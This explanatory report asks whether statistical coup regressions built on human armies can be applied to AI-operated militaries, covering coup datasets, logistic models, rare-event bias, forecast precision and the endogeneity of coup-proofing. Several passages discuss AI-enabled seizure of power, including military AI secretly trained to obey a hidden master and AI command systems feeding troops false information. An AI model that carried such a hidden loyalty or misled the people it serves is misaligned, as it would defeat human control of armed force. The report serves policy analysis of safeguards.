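# Applying statistical models of human coups to AI-operated militaries

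## What is a coup regression, and what would applying it to an AI force mean?

A coup d'état is an attempt by people inside a state, usually army officers, to remove its ruler illegally. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied coups with statistics. They list the coups in a period, record each country's conditions at the time (its wealth, its form of government, when it last had a coup, how its army was organised), and fit an equation that relates these conditions to coups. This work produces claims such as "a country that had a coup recently is more likely to have another", usually with a numerical estimate.

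*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, warns that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It bases part of its case on the history of human coups, in which a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

An AI force is an armed force in which AI systems do the work of soldiers, officers or both. No one has observed an AI force attempting a coup, so people may want to draw on the several hundred recorded attempts by humans. Applying a result from the human armies in the data to an AI force is a transfer. Whether a transfer is sound depends a good deal on which result people apply and what went into it.

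### What counts as a coup attempt

Coup regressions usually start from a list of coups that the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne built at the University of Kentucky. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. The attempt must be illegal, so the list leaves out the Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. It must also be overt, which excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. The perpetrators must come from within the state, so rebels, crowds and foreign armies are excluded. Tanzania's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 is therefore not a coup, but the Iranian coup of 1953 is one despite the CIA's part in it, since Iranians did the overthrowing. Finally,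 the target must be the chief executive, so a police mutiny over food rations does not count.

A coup attempt does not have to involve bloodshed, and it counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet attempt counts as a failure because the plotters deposed Gorbachev for only three days.

To build their list, Powell and Thyne pooled 14 earlier ones, which gave them 2,141 candidate events. They merged duplicates and removed about 800 entries that did not meet the definition or that they could not confirm. Of these, 171 were events they found no evidence for, 167 involved no open move to take power, and 153 were rebel fighting misclassified as coups. That left 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded.

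Powell and Thyne have kept updating the list since. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on rulers who gain or keep power irregularly, counts 245 successful coups in it from 1950 to 2024. If about as many attempts failed as succeeded, as was the case up to 2010, the total for those years is a little under 500 attempts. Africa accounts for a growing share. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, take from the same data "112 coup attempts and 111 successful coups" on the continent since 1950. The 112 must be failed attempts, because the 2011 count already included 169 attempts in Africa. These totals will change. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne added a tentative entry for an attempt in Niger on the 29th and announced that substantial revisions to the data would follow within weeks.

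Other lists use different criteria. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, covers 1945 to early 2026 and holds 1,161 events: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Even without the conspiracies, it is far longer than Powell and Thyne's list. The Center for Systemic Peace compiles a third list. In 2011 its compilers checked it against Powell and Thyne's and added some cases. Powell and Thyne had already used an earlier version of the Center's list as one of their 14 sources. Agreement between two lists on an event is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

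Because of these boundaries, even an excellent regression on the Powell and Thyne data could miss most of what worries Forethought about AI-enabled coups. Forethought names three groups as the most likely to stage such a coup: leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Only the military officials fit the definition comfortably. A president who turns AI units on the legislature has carried out what political scientists call a self-coup, and Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidates. The head of an AI company holds no state office, so a seizure of power from that position would also fall outside the definition unless officials led it or joined in. An auditor who finds that somebody has trained a military AI system to obey a hidden master at a later date has found a plot, which the definition also excludes.

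### From a list of coups to a probability

A statistical model of coups needs cases without coups as well as cases with them, so analysts make a table in which each row is a country-year, meaning one country observed for one year. One column holds a 1 if the country had a coup attempt that year and a 0 if it didn't. The other columns hold the predictors, which are features that might help forecast an attempt, such as income per head, the type of government, the years since the last coup, and the number of separate armed services. The base rate, the share of country-years with an attempt, was about 2.5% from 1979 to 2019.

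A coup regression is a statistical model fitted to such a table. The commonest form is the logistic model:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of a coup attempt in that country and year, the x's are the predictors, and the b's are their coefficients. The constant a determines p when every predictor is zero. The software searches for the values of a and the b's that make the observed pattern of 1s and 0s most probable.

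The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p). At the base rate of 0.025, the odds are 0.025 / 0.975, or 0.0256 (39 to 1 against), and the log-odds are about −3.66. The regression uses log-odds because the sum on the right can be any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Log-odds can also be any number, and every value corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

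A coefficient is the amount by which the log-odds change when its predictor rises by one unit and the other predictors stay the same. Suppose the predictor is "had a coup attempt in the past five years" (1 for yes, 0 for no) and has an invented coefficient of 0.7. For a country at the base rate, changing the predictor from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds from −3.66 to −2.96. This gives odds of 0.0516 and a probability of 0.0516 / 1.0516, or 4.9%. The risk about doubles because adding 0.7 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or 2.01.

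The same coefficient of 0.7 changes the probability of a coup by different amounts depending on where a country starts. It raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.2%, and a probability of 20% to 33.5%. Anyone who states a predictor's effect in percentage points is therefore assuming a starting probability, whether or not they mention it.

Some researchers avoid logarithms. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) uses a linear probability model, in which the coefficient is the change in probability and is the same for a calm country as for a fragile one. This makes the results easy to read, but the model sometimes predicts probabilities below zero. The data are country-months for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, which date events more precisely than country-years but add no coups. The paper's main purpose was to find out which of 66 proposed predictors hold up when the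 rest of the equation changes, using more than three million regressions.

A coefficient in a coup regression measures the association between a feature and coups in the data, given the other variables in the equation. A government could lower its risk by changing the feature only if the feature affects that risk, which the coefficient alone does not show.

### Three kinds of AI force

"AI-operated military" covers at least three arrangements, and they differ in who would have to decide on a coup.

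The mildest case is autonomous weapons under human officers. Machines find and attack targets, perhaps with nobody approving each shot, but people still command the units through much the same chain of command as now. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers lead most coups and that high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders. Those officers keep their posts in such a force, so the potential plotters are the same sort of people as before. But a colonel with a thousand drones has to persuade fewer lieutenants to join a coup.

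A human leader over AI units is a much bigger departure, because machines replace both the soldiers and the officers between the top and the ground. Forethought describes how a country might get there. Tension with a rival mounts, officials hurry to buy robots that replace human soldiers, the head of state insists as commander-in-chief that the machines obey him, and nobody settles what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. Most of the people whom coup regressions describe are absent from this force. The danger comes from whoever gives the orders, unless the machines disobey, in which case it comes from the machines themselves, and nothing in the coup data corresponds to that.

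When AI is used in command posts, human troops carry out plans made partly or wholly by AI systems, which gather reports, recommend or choose targets, move supplies, and draft or even issue orders. False information from these systems could then lead troops into a coup. Soldiers who rely on one system for information might surround a parliament believing they were defending it. They would have joined a coup without choosing to, whether a human plotter had tampered with the system or it had gone wrong by itself. The theories behind the regressions assume that soldiers choose whether to join.

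By late 2026 armed forces had made some progress towards the first and last of these arrangements but almost none towards a leader over AI units. Weapons that pick their own targets have existed since the last century, when Israel developed the Harpy, a drone that circles an area and dives on radar sets without an operator choosing one. In Ukraine both armies have flown drones whose software stays locked on a target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. People still launch these weapons and decide where to send them, and American policy requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. American headquarters use the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges sensor data and helps staff pick out targets, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Officers remain responsible for approving the strikes. The nearest example of an all-machine force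 has been the occasional Ukrainian assault using only ground robots and drones, but human operators steered those from a distance. No state was publicly known to have put fighting units without human soldiers or operators under a single leader. Forethought's warnings, published in April 2025, were conditional on AI far more capable than the systems of that time.

### What could transfer

A government that must decide now how to divide control over military AI cannot wait for a sample of AI coups. Forethought already recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and "coup-proof" any single national AI project. The term comes from the study of human armies, where coup-proofing means the measures leaders take to make a coup harder or less attractive. If coup statistics show how well such measures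 worked on human officers, governments have good reason to consult them.

Applying a coup regression to an AI force raises a problem of external validity, which is whether a result that is true of the cases studied is also true of cases outside the study. A drug trial on healthy adults may be flawless and still leave a doctor unsure about infants. Coup research had this problem before AI. Powell and Thyne place 36.5% of coup attempts up to 2010 in Africa, 31.9% in the Americas and only 2.6%, or twelve attempts, in Europe, so a scholar who applies a worldwide coefficient to Belgium is relying partly on what happened in countries like Bolivia. But Belgium and Bolivia both have human officers with careers, families and a fear of prison, and an AI force may have no such officers. In a table of country-years, the share of the army that is AI would be zero in every row, so a regression on that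 table could not estimate how that share affects the risk of a coup.

Some results of a coup regression might apply to an AI force even if others do not. This report therefore treats four of them separately: the ranking of countries by risk, the direction of an effect, its size, and the mechanism behind it.

Ranking countries by risk is the least demanding use of these models. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by four master's students, uses models of 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 in this way, to screen for countries worth a closer look. Its scores are poor estimates of probability. It describes Haiti's 2024 score of 0.3 as relatively low, though that is twelve times the base rate. Analysts of rare events often re-weight their data so that the events make up a larger share, which would produce scores like these but can still leave countries in a sensible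 order. The ranking would transfer to AI forces if the countries now at high risk were also the ones at high risk after automating their armies. That could hold if automation raised every country's log-odds of a coup by the same amount, but it could easily fail if only some countries automated. If a stable democracy has a 1% risk and a less stable state has a 5% risk, and only the democracy adopts an AI force that adds 2 to its log-odds, the democracy's risk rises to 6.9%, above the other state's. Forethought's claim that AI could bring coups to established democracies is partly a claim that the ranking will not transfer.

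The direction of a coefficient is its sign, which shows whether a feature goes with more coups or fewer. Applying a direction to an AI force means claiming, for example, that splitting the armed forces into rival units makes a coup less likely whether people or machines fill the units. Political scientists call this kind of split counterbalancing, and the advice to buy military AI from several providers resembles it. A direction is useful even without a number, since a government choosing between one supplier and three mainly wants to know which choice makes a coup less likely. But a direction is easier to get wrong than it sounds, because rival units that run copies of the same software are separate only on paper.

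Carrying over the size of an effect requires much more. The size is the coefficient itself, 0.7 in the example above, and a government needs it to judge whether a safeguard is worth its drawbacks. Splitting an army, for example, means that generals fight with divided forces. The coefficient alone doesn't give a probability, which also requires the constant a, either carried over from the human model or estimated anew. Doubling the odds raises a risk of one in a thousand by a tenth of a percentage point and a risk of one in five by more than thirteen points, and nobody knows which of these an AI force would resemble.

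The last element is the mechanism, which explains why the feature and coups occur together. Gassebner and colleagues open their paper with a remark by the political scientist Adam Przeworski that we still do not know why people with guns ever obey people without them. As a working answer, they assume that officers calculate whether a coup is worth attempting. Officers multiply the gain from a successful coup by its chance of success, subtract the loss from a failed one multiplied by its chance of failure, and act if the result is better than staying loyal. Historically, about half of coup attempts have succeeded, and plotters who fail risk exile, torture or execution. Each predictor affects one of the terms in this calculation. Natural resources increase the gain from success, a repressive regime increases the loss from failure, and an army split into many parts lowers the chance of success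 because plotters in different units find it harder to coordinate in secret.

A mechanism behind human coups could also operate in an AI force, even if its effect were a different size. For example, plotters in an AI force could find it hard to coordinate in secret, and splitting that force could make it harder, even if the coefficient from human armies were off by a factor of five. Conversely, a regression can measure a correlation without establishing its cause. The LSE students find that stronger judicial constraints on the executive go with higher coup risk, the opposite of what one would expect, and suggest that ruling groups may be using the courts as weapons. Anyone applying this finding to an AI force would first have to check that explanation, because a link that depends on officers' grievances against partisan judges has no obvious counterpart among machines.

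## How much can a few hundred coups reveal?

Suppose a dataset covers 6,153 country-years, of which 155 (2.5%) contain a coup attempt. The rest often come from the same calm countries decade after decade, so most of the information about coups comes from those 155. Their small number limits what a regression can establish about human armies, and therefore what anyone can apply to an AI force.

### Why quiet years add so little

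How much a row of data reduces the uncertainty about the coefficients depends on p(1 − p), where p is the coup probability the model gives that row. A row with p = 0.01 contributes 0.0099 and a row with p = 0.2 contributes 0.16, about sixteen times as much. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) points out that rows with a coup tend to have higher values of p if the model explains anything. An extra coup therefore adds more information than an extra year without one.

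They conclude from this that researchers can skip most of the rows without an event. Their own table of pairs of countries had 303,814 rows and only 1,042 wars, and they say a researcher could delete nearly 300,000 of the peaceful rows with only a minor effect on the conclusions. They would seldom collect more than two to five rows without an event for each row with one.

A table thinned like this makes the event look common, so the analyst has to correct the constant afterwards by subtracting

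ln[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (s / (1 − s)) ]

where τ is the true base rate and s is the share of events in the thinned table. If coups make up half the table and 2.5% of real country-years, the correction is ln 39, or 3.66. If the LSE students balanced their data half and half, which is only a guess, the correction turns Haiti's score of 0.3 into about 1.1%, less than half the base rate.

An invented example shows how little extra rows help. Suppose that some feature is present in a third of the 6,153 country-years, and that 78 of the 155 coup years fall in that third. The feature then roughly doubles the odds of a coup. For a single yes-or-no predictor, the standard error of the coefficient (roughly, how far the estimate is likely to stray from the truth) is

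√( 1/78 + 1/77 + 1/1,973 + 1/4,025 ) = 0.163

The first two numbers are the counts of coup years with and without the feature, and the last two are the same counts for years without a coup. With the usual 95% range, the feature then multiplies the odds of a coup by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.8. Splitting every year into months increases the table to 73,836 rows and shrinks the last two fractions almost to zero, but the standard error falls only to 0.161 and the range is still 1.5 to 2.8.

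Having fewer coups widens the range much more. If six of Europe's twelve attempts had the feature and six did not, the same doubling of the odds would come with a range from about 0.65 to about 6. The data would then be consistent with the feature cutting the odds by about a third or multiplying them by about six.

Even 155 overstates the evidence, because coups are not independent of each other. *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), counts 491 attempts in 97 countries between 1950 and early September 2023. Bolivia had 23 of them, Argentina 20, Sudan 17, Venezuela and Haiti 13 each and Burundi 11. These six countries account for a fifth of all attempts, and anything peculiar to Bolivia enters the data 23 times. Gassebner and colleagues note that 14% of coups happen in a country that has already had one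 that year. They group rows by country when they compute standard errors, which allows for some of this dependence.

Gaps in the records remove still more coups. When Michael Ward, a political scientist at Duke University, and the data scientist Andreas Beger prepared a coup forecast for 2017, about 30% of the attempts since 1960 dropped out of their data. The technical post, Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*, attributes this mostly to missing World Bank figures such as income per head. Many of the gaps were in newly independent former colonies, where one might expect a military coup. The forecasters also left out the size of the army, its budget and the number of competing security organisations because the records were too patchy, although these are the predictors that somebody designing an AI force would most want to know about.

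### Errors in a known direction

Having few events makes estimates imprecise and biased. King and Zeng show that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events.

Their explanation is roughly this. Suppose that coups become more likely as unrest rises, and that we have data on thousands of quiet years but only five coup years. We can then estimate how much unrest a country can have without a coup much more precisely than how little unrest there can be when a coup does happen. The calmest of the five coup years almost always had more unrest than the calmest coup year that could have occurred. The fitted model therefore sets the boundary between safe and dangerous years at too high a level of unrest, and classifies some dangerous years as safe.

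For a simple model with one predictor and a known coefficient of 1, King and Zeng approximate the error in the constant as

(p̄ − 0.5) / ( n p̄ (1 − p̄) )

where n is the number of rows and p̄ is the average probability. Since n p̄ is the number of events, this comes to about −0.5 divided by the number of coups. With 155 coups the constant is about 0.003 too low, which nobody would notice. With Europe's twelve it is about 0.04 too low, which cuts a small probability by about 4%.

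The errors are larger when the model must also estimate the coefficient. In King and Zeng's simulations, the event occurred in 2.8% of rows, and moving the predictor from a low value to a high one truly raised the risk about sevenfold. With 2,000 rows, or about 56 events, the ordinary and corrected estimates of that increase differed by 28 percentage points on average. With 500 rows, or about 14 events, they differed by 128 points. Even with 20,000 rows, they differed by 53.5 points when events occurred in only 0.15% of rows. King and Zeng expect the corrections to matter most below a few thousand rows and below about 5% events. A worldwide coup regression is at the edge of that range, and a regression on one region or one decade is well within it.

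Their remedy has two steps. The analyst first estimates the bias in each coefficient and subtracts it. The second step deals with the fact that even unbiased coefficients are uncertain. At the base rate of 2.5%, raising the log-odds by 1 gives a probability of 6.5%, and lowering them by 1 gives 0.9%. The two average 3.7%, so an analyst who is that unsure of the log-odds should report a probability above 2.5%. King and Zeng's approximation adds

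(0.5 − p) p (1 − p) V

to the estimated probability, where V is the variance of the estimated log-odds. With V = 1 it also gives 3.7%. The correction grows with the uncertainty, so an analyst who starts from a low human base rate and is very unsure how it applies to an AI force should end up with a higher figure than the human one.

Political scientists also use an older alternative, which the statistician David Firth published in 1993. Ordinary fitting chooses the coefficients that maximise the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed pattern of 1s and 0s. Firth's method multiplies the likelihood by a penalty, the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. This matrix measures how much information the data would carry about the coefficients if those values were true. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero.

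In *Estimating logit models with small samples*, Rainey and McCaskey (2021) tested Firth's method on simulated data with 30 to 210 rows. In the worst case, with 30 rows and nine predictors, the ordinary method overstated the coefficient by 122% on average and Firth's by 12%. Reducing bias usually makes estimates vary more from sample to sample, but Firth's varied less, and this mattered more than the reduction in bias.

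Events made up between 28% and 50% of rows in these simulations, so the number of rows is a poor guide to how the methods would perform on coups, which are much rarer. A better guide is the number of events per predictor, a measure Rainey and McCaskey take from biostatistics. Their worst case had little more than one event per predictor, and their easiest, where the ordinary method was only about 3% off, had about twenty. A regression with 155 coups and ten predictors has about fifteen, so it should be fairly reliable. That ratio soon falls too low if a researcher adds the interactions and regional terms needed to study how an effect varies between armies.

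King and Zeng also tried Firth's method, and its estimates were almost always within half a percent of theirs. Firth's method has an advantage for studying new kinds of armed force. If no country with some feature has ever had a coup, the ordinary method has no finite estimate, because making the coefficient more negative always improves the fit. Firth's method still gives a finite estimate. The first few years of data on countries with AI forces would very probably include no coups, and an estimate from so few years would depend heavily on the method's penalty.

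None of these corrections adds a coup to the table. In the example above, the range of 1.5 to 2.8 would hardly change.

### What a warning is worth

Many people would want to use a coup model to issue warnings, and here the rarity of coups does the most damage. Imagine a model that catches 80% of coup years and correctly clears 80% of quiet ones. Applied to the 6,153 country-years, it gives these results:

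| | Coup attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 124 | 1,200 | 1,324 |
| No alarm | 31 | 4,798 | 4,829 |
| Total | 155 | 5,998 | 6,153 |

Of the 1,324 alarms, 124 are correct, or about 9%. The model is still informative, since a country with an alarm has nearly four times the average risk, and a country without one has a risk of 0.6%, about a quarter of the average. But a government that arrested its generals at every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. For half the alarms to be correct while the model still caught 80% of coups, it would have to raise no alarm in about 98% of the years without a coup, instead of 80%.

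The share of alarms that are correct, or precision, depends on the base rate as well as on the model. If coups happened in one country-year in a hundred, the same model would be right in about 4% of its alarms. At one in a thousand, it would be right in 0.4%. Nobody knows the base rate for AI forces, so even if the model worked as well on them as on human armies, nobody could say how likely an alarm was to be correct. Overall accuracy does not show this problem, because a model that never gave an alarm would be right about 97.5% of the country-years.

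The forecasts by Ward and Beger show the same pattern with real coups. They trained their models on 1960 to 2006 and tested them on 2007 to 2016. Given a random coup year and a random quiet year from the test period, the models score the coup year higher about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (Forecasters call this number the AUC, for "area under the curve".) Precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, was only about 5% when averaged over every threshold a forecaster might set. Guessing would have scored around 2%, since there were only two to four attempts a year among some 160 countries. Predictive Heuristics reports that most of the positive predictions were false alarms.

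### Three million regressions

With so few coups and so many candidate explanations, a researcher who tries enough combinations of predictors will probably find one that supports a favourite theory. Gassebner and colleagues counted about a hundred proposed causes of coups in the literature. They tested 66 of these using data on 465 coups, or about seven coups for each proposed cause.

They used extreme bounds analysis. Every regression included seven variables that had appeared in at least a dozen of 42 earlier studies: income per head, economic growth, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and three terms for the time since the last one. They then combined each of the other 59 candidate variables with every possible set of up to three of the rest, which took about 32,500 regressions per candidate.

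They ran the whole analysis twice. One version gave each world region its own constant, so it mostly compared countries with their neighbours. The other gave each country its own constant, so it compared each country with itself at other times. The three million regressions are the total for both versions.

They judged each predictor by how much of the distribution of its estimated coefficients lay on one side of zero. A share of 0.5 means that half the estimates are positive and half are negative, and a share of 1 means that they all have the same sign. They required a share of at least 0.9, though some statisticians ask for 0.95. The table shows some of the results.

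| Predictor | Regional constants | Country constants |
|---|---|---|
| Country has had a coup before | 0.997 | 0.678 |
| Government crises | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Economic growth | 0.956 | 0.930 |
| Purges | 0.935 | 0.952 |
| Secure property rights | 0.915 | 0.952 |
| Severity of civil war | 0.869 | 0.962 |
| Chief executive is a military officer | 0.863 | 0.781 |
| Number of soldiers | 0.741 | 0.505 |
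| Income per head | 0.704 | 0.799 |
| Democracy | 0.616 | 0.526 |
| Number of rival military organisations | 0.506 | 0.624 |

With regional constants included, three of the seven standard variables passed the threshold, namely slow economic growth, an earlier coup and the time since the last one. Eight of the other 59 variables also passed. Coups were more likely in countries with government crises, purges, general strikes, state repression or general political instability, and less likely where the population was growing fast, property rights were secure or many neighbours were democracies. Of these eight, only government crises passed the stricter threshold of 0.95.

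With a constant for each country, the list was similar, but riots replaced strikes, and civil war, a small population and the age of the regime were added. The record of earlier coups dropped out, as Gassebner and colleagues expected, because that variable hardly changes within a country and stays the same after the first coup.

Two of the surviving variables were linked to coups in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Repression was expected to deter coups, but repressive governments had more of them. Gassebner and colleagues explained this afterwards with a theory in which rulers use repression knowing that it may backfire. Population growth was linked to fewer coups, although the only earlier study to test it had linked it to more, and they had no explanation for this. These results are a reason for caution about applying plausible mechanisms to AI forces when the numbers don't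 carry over, because a prediction based on a plausible mechanism was wrong even for human armies.

Income and democracy clearly failed the test in both versions, even though 33 of the 42 earlier studies had included income. So did every characteristic of the military: its size, its budget, its spending per soldier, the growth of that spending, whether an officer ran the country, and how many rival organisations the armed forces contained. The number of rival organisations is the usual measure of counterbalancing, and its sign was the least consistent of any variable when the regressions included regional constants. The only variable that passed and that governments largely control is the security of property rights, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because its regressions used about 15,000 country-months on average, against about 47,000 for most of the others.

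Gassebner and colleagues warn twice against concluding from this that the structure of an army makes no difference to coups. They say their test is very demanding, and that failing it is no evidence that a variable is irrelevant.

A real influence on coups can go undetected for several reasons. One is that the analysis assumes each variable, or sometimes its logarithm, has a straight-line effect, and some influences don't follow a straight line. Cebotari and colleagues used machine-learning models built from decision trees, which can detect thresholds. In their results, lower income went with more coups up to about 2,500 dollars per head, adjusted for prices, and income made little difference above that. Coup risk was low in both full democracies and the harshest autocracies and higher in between, and a straight line fitted to such a pattern could easily be flat.

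Every regression also included the country's coup history. If dividing an army works by preventing a first coup, controlling for that history hides part of its effect. Leaders may divide their armies because they fear a coup, which would mask any protection the division gives them.

Military variables did help to predict coups in the IMF results. Rising military spending went with fewer coups, particularly after 2000 and in sub-Saharan Africa, while armed forces above about 1% of the labour force went with more. But Cebotari and colleagues did not test whether these links held across thousands of alternative equations, so their results do not overturn the earlier test. The worldwide evidence on army structure gives a weak hint, at best, to a government choosing how to organise an AI force.

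### From some human armies to others

Anyone who forecasts with a coup regression is already applying it to cases outside its data, because the data don't include next year's armies. The accuracy of past forecasts is therefore a modest test of how well these models apply to new cases.

*Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger, 2017) gave Burundi the highest risk of any country, at 12%. Turkey's risk was 10%, made up of 4% for a successful coup and 6% for a failed one. Ward and Beger expected about five attempts worldwide. They also tested the models on past years, using only data available up to a given year to forecast the next. For 2016 this ranked Turkey 11th for a failed coup and 26th for any attempt, whereas the forecast for 2015 had not marked it as high-risk. The 2016 ranking was respectable, since the attempt that July surprised most people. But it was the only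 attempt of 2016, so the year supplied just one event for judging the models.

The United States ranked 103rd of 161 countries, with a risk of 2%, well above that of almost all other rich democracies. Ward and Beger trace this to infant mortality, which is higher in America than in its peers. Infant mortality is useful in such a model because, in most of the data, it identifies poor countries with weak states, but it may not indicate a weak state among rich democracies. Forethought is concerned with established democracies, where the models rely on proxies fitted mostly to data from other kinds of countries.

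Because coups are rare, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, forecast any removal of a leader that broke the state's own rules, whether by coup, revolt or assassination. That gave them 45 events from March 2001 to March 2014, compared with 16 coups up to the end of 2013. They delivered their forecast for April to September 2014 on 8 May, naming Thailand among the five or so countries most at risk. The Thai army seized power two weeks later. Bosnia and Herzegovina was also on the list but had no such change. They acknowledge that a classic military coup and a popular revolution are likely to have different causes, so the extra events are only partly relevant. Pooling coups with self-coups and revolts to study AI forces would likewise add events that are only partly relevant.

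CoupCast, a project of the One Earth Future foundation, issued its estimates monthly. Monthly forecasts are more useful to an embassy than yearly ones, but they are harder to get right because a yearly base rate of 2.5% is only about 0.2% a month. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred alarms from the model in the false-alarm table would be correct.

**The base rate changes over time.** By the IMF's count, coups peaked at 18 in 1966, and averaged 12 a year in the 1960s but three a year from 2010 to 2019. Ward and Beger thought their forecast of five for 2017 was probably too high, because their models were trained mostly on years with five to ten attempts, while the years after 2001 had two to four. They did not claim to know why coups had declined, but suggested mobile phones and the internet as possible causes. Plotters used to seize the radio station to convince everyone that the coup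 had already succeeded. People are harder to convince when the president can appear on television by video call, as Turkey's did in 2016.

Coups then became more common again, with 15 attempts between 2020 and early September 2023, all but one of them in sub-Saharan Africa. That region has about fifty countries, so its rate was close to 8% per country per year, against roughly 0.2% in the rest of the world. Phones had not become scarcer, so if they did suppress coups, something else outweighed their effect in the Sahel. The tentative entry for August 2026, in Niger, is from the same region.

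If only the base rate of coups drifted, the problem would be mild. The analyst would adjust the model's constant and keep the coefficients, and the ranking of countries would stay the same. If the base rate halved, for instance, subtracting about 0.7 from the constant would nearly correct the probabilities.

The ranking held up well in the best test across periods. Cebotari and colleagues trained their model on 1970 to 2019 and scored it on 2020 to 2022, which gave an AUC of 0.878. Nine of ten countries with recent coups were among the 25 that the model rated most at risk, and the exception was Myanmar. Sixteen of the 25 had no coup, so most of the alarms were false, even over several years. The test was also retrospective, because the IMF economists chose their variables and wrote up the results after the coups had happened. They report that the model picked up lasting differences between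 countries more than passing shocks, so it identified poor, young, unstable states with earlier coups. It was also forecasting the later behaviour of much the same armies. Sudan's long history of attempts, for example, was already in the training data.

Cebotari and colleagues' separate results for different regions and periods are less reassuring. In most samples, coups were more common when a country had a weak external balance, meaning it imported much more than it exported. In sub-Saharan Africa, they were more common when the balance was stronger. Cebotari and colleagues attribute this to oil, since high oil prices improve the trade balance and also make power more worth seizing. Worldwide, the most autocratic governments had few coups, but in sub-Saharan Africa coups generally happened under the most autocratic governments.

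Effect sizes and thresholds also changed. Over the full period, coup risk rose when government revenue fell below 10% of national income, but in the sample from 2000 onwards the threshold was 18%. Economic instability was the main driver of coups in the Middle East and Central Asia until the early 1990s, then stopped mattering as political unrest took its place. Some of these differences are probably noise, because dividing 293 coups by region and decade leaves few in each group, and a flexible model will find chance patterns in small samples. But a coefficient too noisy to compare between Africa and Asia is no more useful for predicting coups in AI-operated militaries than one that really changed.

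The IMF's explanation for the trade balance shows how a predictor's effect can reverse direction. A trade surplus means something different in an oil state than elsewhere, so it affects a different part of the plotters' calculation. Many predictors could change meaning in this way if machines replaced soldiers. Army size, for example, currently indicates how many people might join or resist a coup, but in an AI force it might indicate neither. Some of a regression's signs reverse between Bolivia and Niger even though both militaries have human officers, so there is less reason to expect them to hold for an AI force.

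## Does coup-proofing prevent coups, or do leaders adopt it when coups are unlikely?

Leaders organise their armies with coups in mind. A president may create a presidential guard because he distrusts his officers. If presidents with guards then face more coups than presidents without them, the guards may have caused none of the difference. A model's coefficient on guards would combine the effect of the guards with the effect of whatever led presidents to create them.

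Statisticians call this problem endogeneity. A predictor is endogenous if coup risk affects it, or if something else affects both. Either way, its coefficient does not measure its effect on coup risk.

### How the choice distorts the comparison

Suppose that in a sample of 2,000 country-years, half are fragile and half are stable. Without counterbalancing, the chance of a coup attempt is 8% in a fragile country-year and 1% in a stable one. Suppose also that counterbalancing halves the risk wherever leaders adopt it, and that danger prompts them to adopt it in 80% of the fragile country-years, compared with 20% of the stable ones.

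The 1,000 country-years with counterbalancing then include 800 fragile ones, where it halves the risk of a coup attempt to 4%, and 200 stable ones, where it halves the risk to 0.5%. The fragile ones produce 32 attempts and the stable ones produce 1, for an overall rate of 3.3%. The 1,000 without counterbalancing include 200 fragile ones at 8% and 800 stable ones at 1%, which produce 16 and 8 attempts, for an overall rate of 2.4%. The countries with counterbalancing therefore have over a third more coup attempts, even though it halves the risk in each of them.

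If the shares are reversed, so that 20% of the fragile country-years and 80% of the stable ones have counterbalancing, there are 12 attempts in the country-years with it (1.2%) and 66 in those without it (6.6%). Counterbalancing then appears to prevent more than four in five attempts, when it actually prevents half.

| Share adopting (fragile / stable) | Rate with counterbalancing | Rate without | Coefficient |
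|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 3.3% | 2.4% | +0.33 |
| 71% / 29% | 3.0% | 3.0% | about 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 2.25% | 4.5% | −0.72 |
| 20% / 80% | 1.2% | 6.6% | −1.76 |

The last column gives the coefficient from a logistic regression with counterbalancing as its only predictor. The true effect is about −0.7 in both fragile and stable countries, but the regression recovers it only when leaders adopt counterbalancing without regard to risk. In the second row, counterbalancing appears to have no effect, although it still halves the risk of a coup. In the extreme bounds analysis by Gassebner and colleagues, the coefficient on the number of rival military organisations had no consistent sign. A moderate tendency for endangered leaders to divide their armies could produce that result even if dividing them reduced the risk.

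Comparing fragile country-years only with each other gives the correct coup rates, 4% with counterbalancing and 8% without. But no data set records fragility directly, so researchers use stand-ins such as income, unrest and past coups. Suppose that unrest occurs in 75% of fragile country-years and 25% of stable ones, and that leaders adopt counterbalancing in 80% of fragile country-years and 20% of stable ones, as in the first pattern. Among country-years with unrest, the coup rates are then 3.7% with counterbalancing and 4.0% without. Among those without unrest, they are 2.5% and 1.5%. Controlling for unrest therefore removes only part of the distortion, and counterbalancing still looks almost useless where there is unrest and harmful where there isn't.

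Giving each country its own constant removes lasting differences between countries, such as Bolivia being generally riskier than Belgium. It does not help if the same country is fragile in some years and stable in others, and its leaders decide when to coup-proof accordingly. More data would not help either, because a hundred times as many country-years in the same proportions would cut the standard errors to a tenth but give the same misleading 3.3% and 2.4%.

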